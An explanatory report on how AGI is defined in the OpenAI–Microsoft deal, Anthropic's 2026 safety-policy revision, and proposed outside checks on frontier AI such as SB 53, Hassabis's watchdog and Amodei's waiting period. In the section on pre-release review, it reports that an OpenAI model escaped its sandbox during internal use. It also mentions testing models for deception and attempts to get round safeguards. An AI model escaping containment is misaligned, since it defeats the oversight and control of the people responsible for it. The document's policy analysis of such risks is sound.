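AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of mental work that people can, but companies define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had privately agreed to define it as a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profits.

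Large payments depended on the definition of AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, under terms the companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft and Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived. If a company with $30 billion in annual revenue owed its partner a fifth of that revenue until it reached AGI, declaring AGI a year early would save it $6 billion. The partner would lose the same amount, so it would have an equal reason to deny that AGI had arrived.

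The 2025 terms dealt with this conflict by having an independent expert panel verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. They dropped the clause two months later, as Willison recounts in a history of it.

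OpenAI (2026) announced the present agreement on 27 April. It keeps Microsoft as OpenAI's primary cloud partner and aims for "greater predictability". An expert panel could have made a self-serving declaration of AGI harder, but its members would still have had to decide what AGI means, with billions of dollars depending on their answer. Fixed dates and percentages are much easier to enforce than a condition that depends on that judgment.

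Google DeepMind's definitions of AGI affect its prestige more than its contracts. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, its co-founder Hassabis defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, is more precise. At its "competent" level, a system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult over a wide range of mental tasks. *Levels of AGI* judges a system by what it can do, whether or not it has been deployed, because legal and social obstacles can delay the deployment of a capable system.

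None of these definitions includes a maximum failure rate. The profit test comes closest, since customers have to keep paying, but they already pay for unreliable coding assistants. The comparison with a median adult could include reliability if testers counted every attempt and every serious mistake. If they compared only average scores, an agent could match the median clerk on refunds and still occasionally pay $1 million to a fraudster, a mistake no clerk would make.

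A contract could avoid this problem by naming a set of jobs, requiring success on the first attempt, and allowing serious failures no more often than competent professionals make them. The announcement would come later than under a best-of-four test, but customers could rely on it more.

### Anthropic's revision of its safety policy

Commercial pressure could also change what a company does when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the pause would have applied to deployment as well. Anthropic replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026.

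Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its safety policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review.

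The person who led the revision wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had pushed for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. Such distortion is a fair reason to change a policy, because a company that must meet a badly chosen requirement may spend months on it while neglecting a more serious danger. The long preparation suggests that Anthropic didn't rewrite the policy just to get one model out.

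Critics saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but not to let it interfere much with its business.

Competition clearly had some influence, because Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The pressure mainly changed what Anthropic promised to do after a model crossed a threshold, which can matter more than where the threshold is.

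Anthropic has still delayed work since then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

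The delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing to interfere with its business plans. But critics are right that the company gave up something valuable, because under the old policy outsiders could point to a commitment and ask why Anthropic hadn't paused. Now they learn about a delay if Anthropic chooses to announce it, and they can't easily tell when it should have paused and didn't. The policy has also kept changing, and Anthropic lists three more versions between April and May 2026.

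### Four kinds of outside check

If competition makes it hard for one company to wait, a rule that applies to all companies could help. Even without such a rule, US officials have already delayed releases. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that they improvised restrictions twice in the summer of 2026, first for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then for GPT-5.6.

The main options would divide the work differently:

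| Option | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | The developer; the state can sue over violations | None beyond preparing the required reports |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with regular updates | The body, federal agencies and national laboratories | Up to 30 days before release |
| Amodei's plan | Lawmakers and a government agency | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company | 60–90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next; longer if the government blocks it |
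| A fixed test period before internal use, such as Anthropic's | The company, unless a law sets the period | The company, unless it gives outsiders access | 14 days in Anthropic's version, which covers only research on stronger models |

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when the law was already in force. The law helps outsiders see how a company sets its thresholds, but it can't stop all the companies from lowering them together.

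Hassabis's plan would give the decision to a body resembling FINRA, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The new body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those for dangerous abilities, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

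A thirty-day review seems realistic, since SecureBio finished testing GPT-6.2 for biological risks in 18 days, possibly without delaying its release. But Hassabis doesn't give a pass mark, and a model could pass a national security review even if it often pays the wrong refund. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped the watchdog would be operating before the end of 2026. By early December, according to VandeHei and Allen, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but there were no new laws.

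A review before release would also miss harm that happens earlier. OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox during internal use, before any customer had it. Amodei's plan would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees could then check whether the company's safeguards work as described.

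The waiting period in Amodei's plan addresses the more specific danger that AI models might build better models so quickly that people lose track of what is happening. The wait would restrict the use of a new model in research on stronger ones, so it needn't delay sales to the public. Amodei would let a government agency extend the wait considerably.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate the effect of the 60–90 day wait. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about 2 months later and nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Under the same conditions, a 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty.

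In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by only 2 or 3 days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even so, a delay of several weeks at one company may do little to slow the technology.

### What a fixed test period can show

A company that must test for a fixed period can't cut testing short when a rival announces a launch. Outsiders can also easily check that it tested for the full period. But time spent testing isn't by itself evidence that a model is reliable, and two weeks can be enough for one model and far too little for another.

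Suppose a company tests 100 copies of an agent for 14 days. If each task takes 8 hours, it can complete 4,200 trials. If none fail and the trials are independent, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.07%. If each task takes a week, it can complete only 200 trials, and having no failures would show only that the rate is below about 1.5%. In 90 days, it could complete 1,200 week-long trials, and having no failures would lower that limit to 0.25%.

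The minimum period should therefore increase with the length of the tasks the model will do alone. The company should also have to meet an acceptance threshold before the period ends, because otherwise it could satisfy the rule by leaving the model idle for two weeks. An exception for reviewed, low-risk work would make the rule less burdensome.

### Objections to mandatory checks

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that a large developer can absorb the fixed costs of complying, especially if it sells one family of models, while businesses with many small custom models can't. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports his view that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" and that developers themselves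 are responsible for safety.

The worry about fixed costs is sound. If testing cost $5 million per model, a company with one model and $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a firm that adapted small models for 40 clients would owe $200 million. Hassabis's and Amodei's plans would not necessarily impose this cost on the smaller firm, because Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier and Amodei's proposals concern frontier companies. The worry is stronger for a new company whose first frontier model is nearly ready. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

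Exempting small models also has a disadvantage. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise, because these may have few guardrails left. A threshold based on use could cover a small model that controls a dangerous machine without burdening one that sorts recipes.

Like Sacks, Karpf is suspicious of Anthropic's motives, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks an industry competing for customers and investors shouldn't police itself, and that Amodei shouldn't set the pace. It therefore matters who pays for the checks as well as who performs them. Industry would probably provide most of the funding for Hassabis's standards body, so the independent experts on its board would need enough power to fail a large funder's model.

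Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects its decisions to be disputed because the science of assessing their risks is immature. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which wouldn't require anyone to prove that a particular model is safe. A cap would be easier to measure, but it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

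Another objection is that rivals not covered by the rule would catch up. A federal law would largely solve this among American companies, because all of them would wait. But it wouldn't bind a Chinese developer's internal research. Hassabis would apply his tests to foreign models sold in the United States, but a company could avoid them by selling elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. If American developers were eight months ahead, a rule that slowed them by two months would leave them six months ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as restrictions on chips. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so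 it would probably require an agreement with China.
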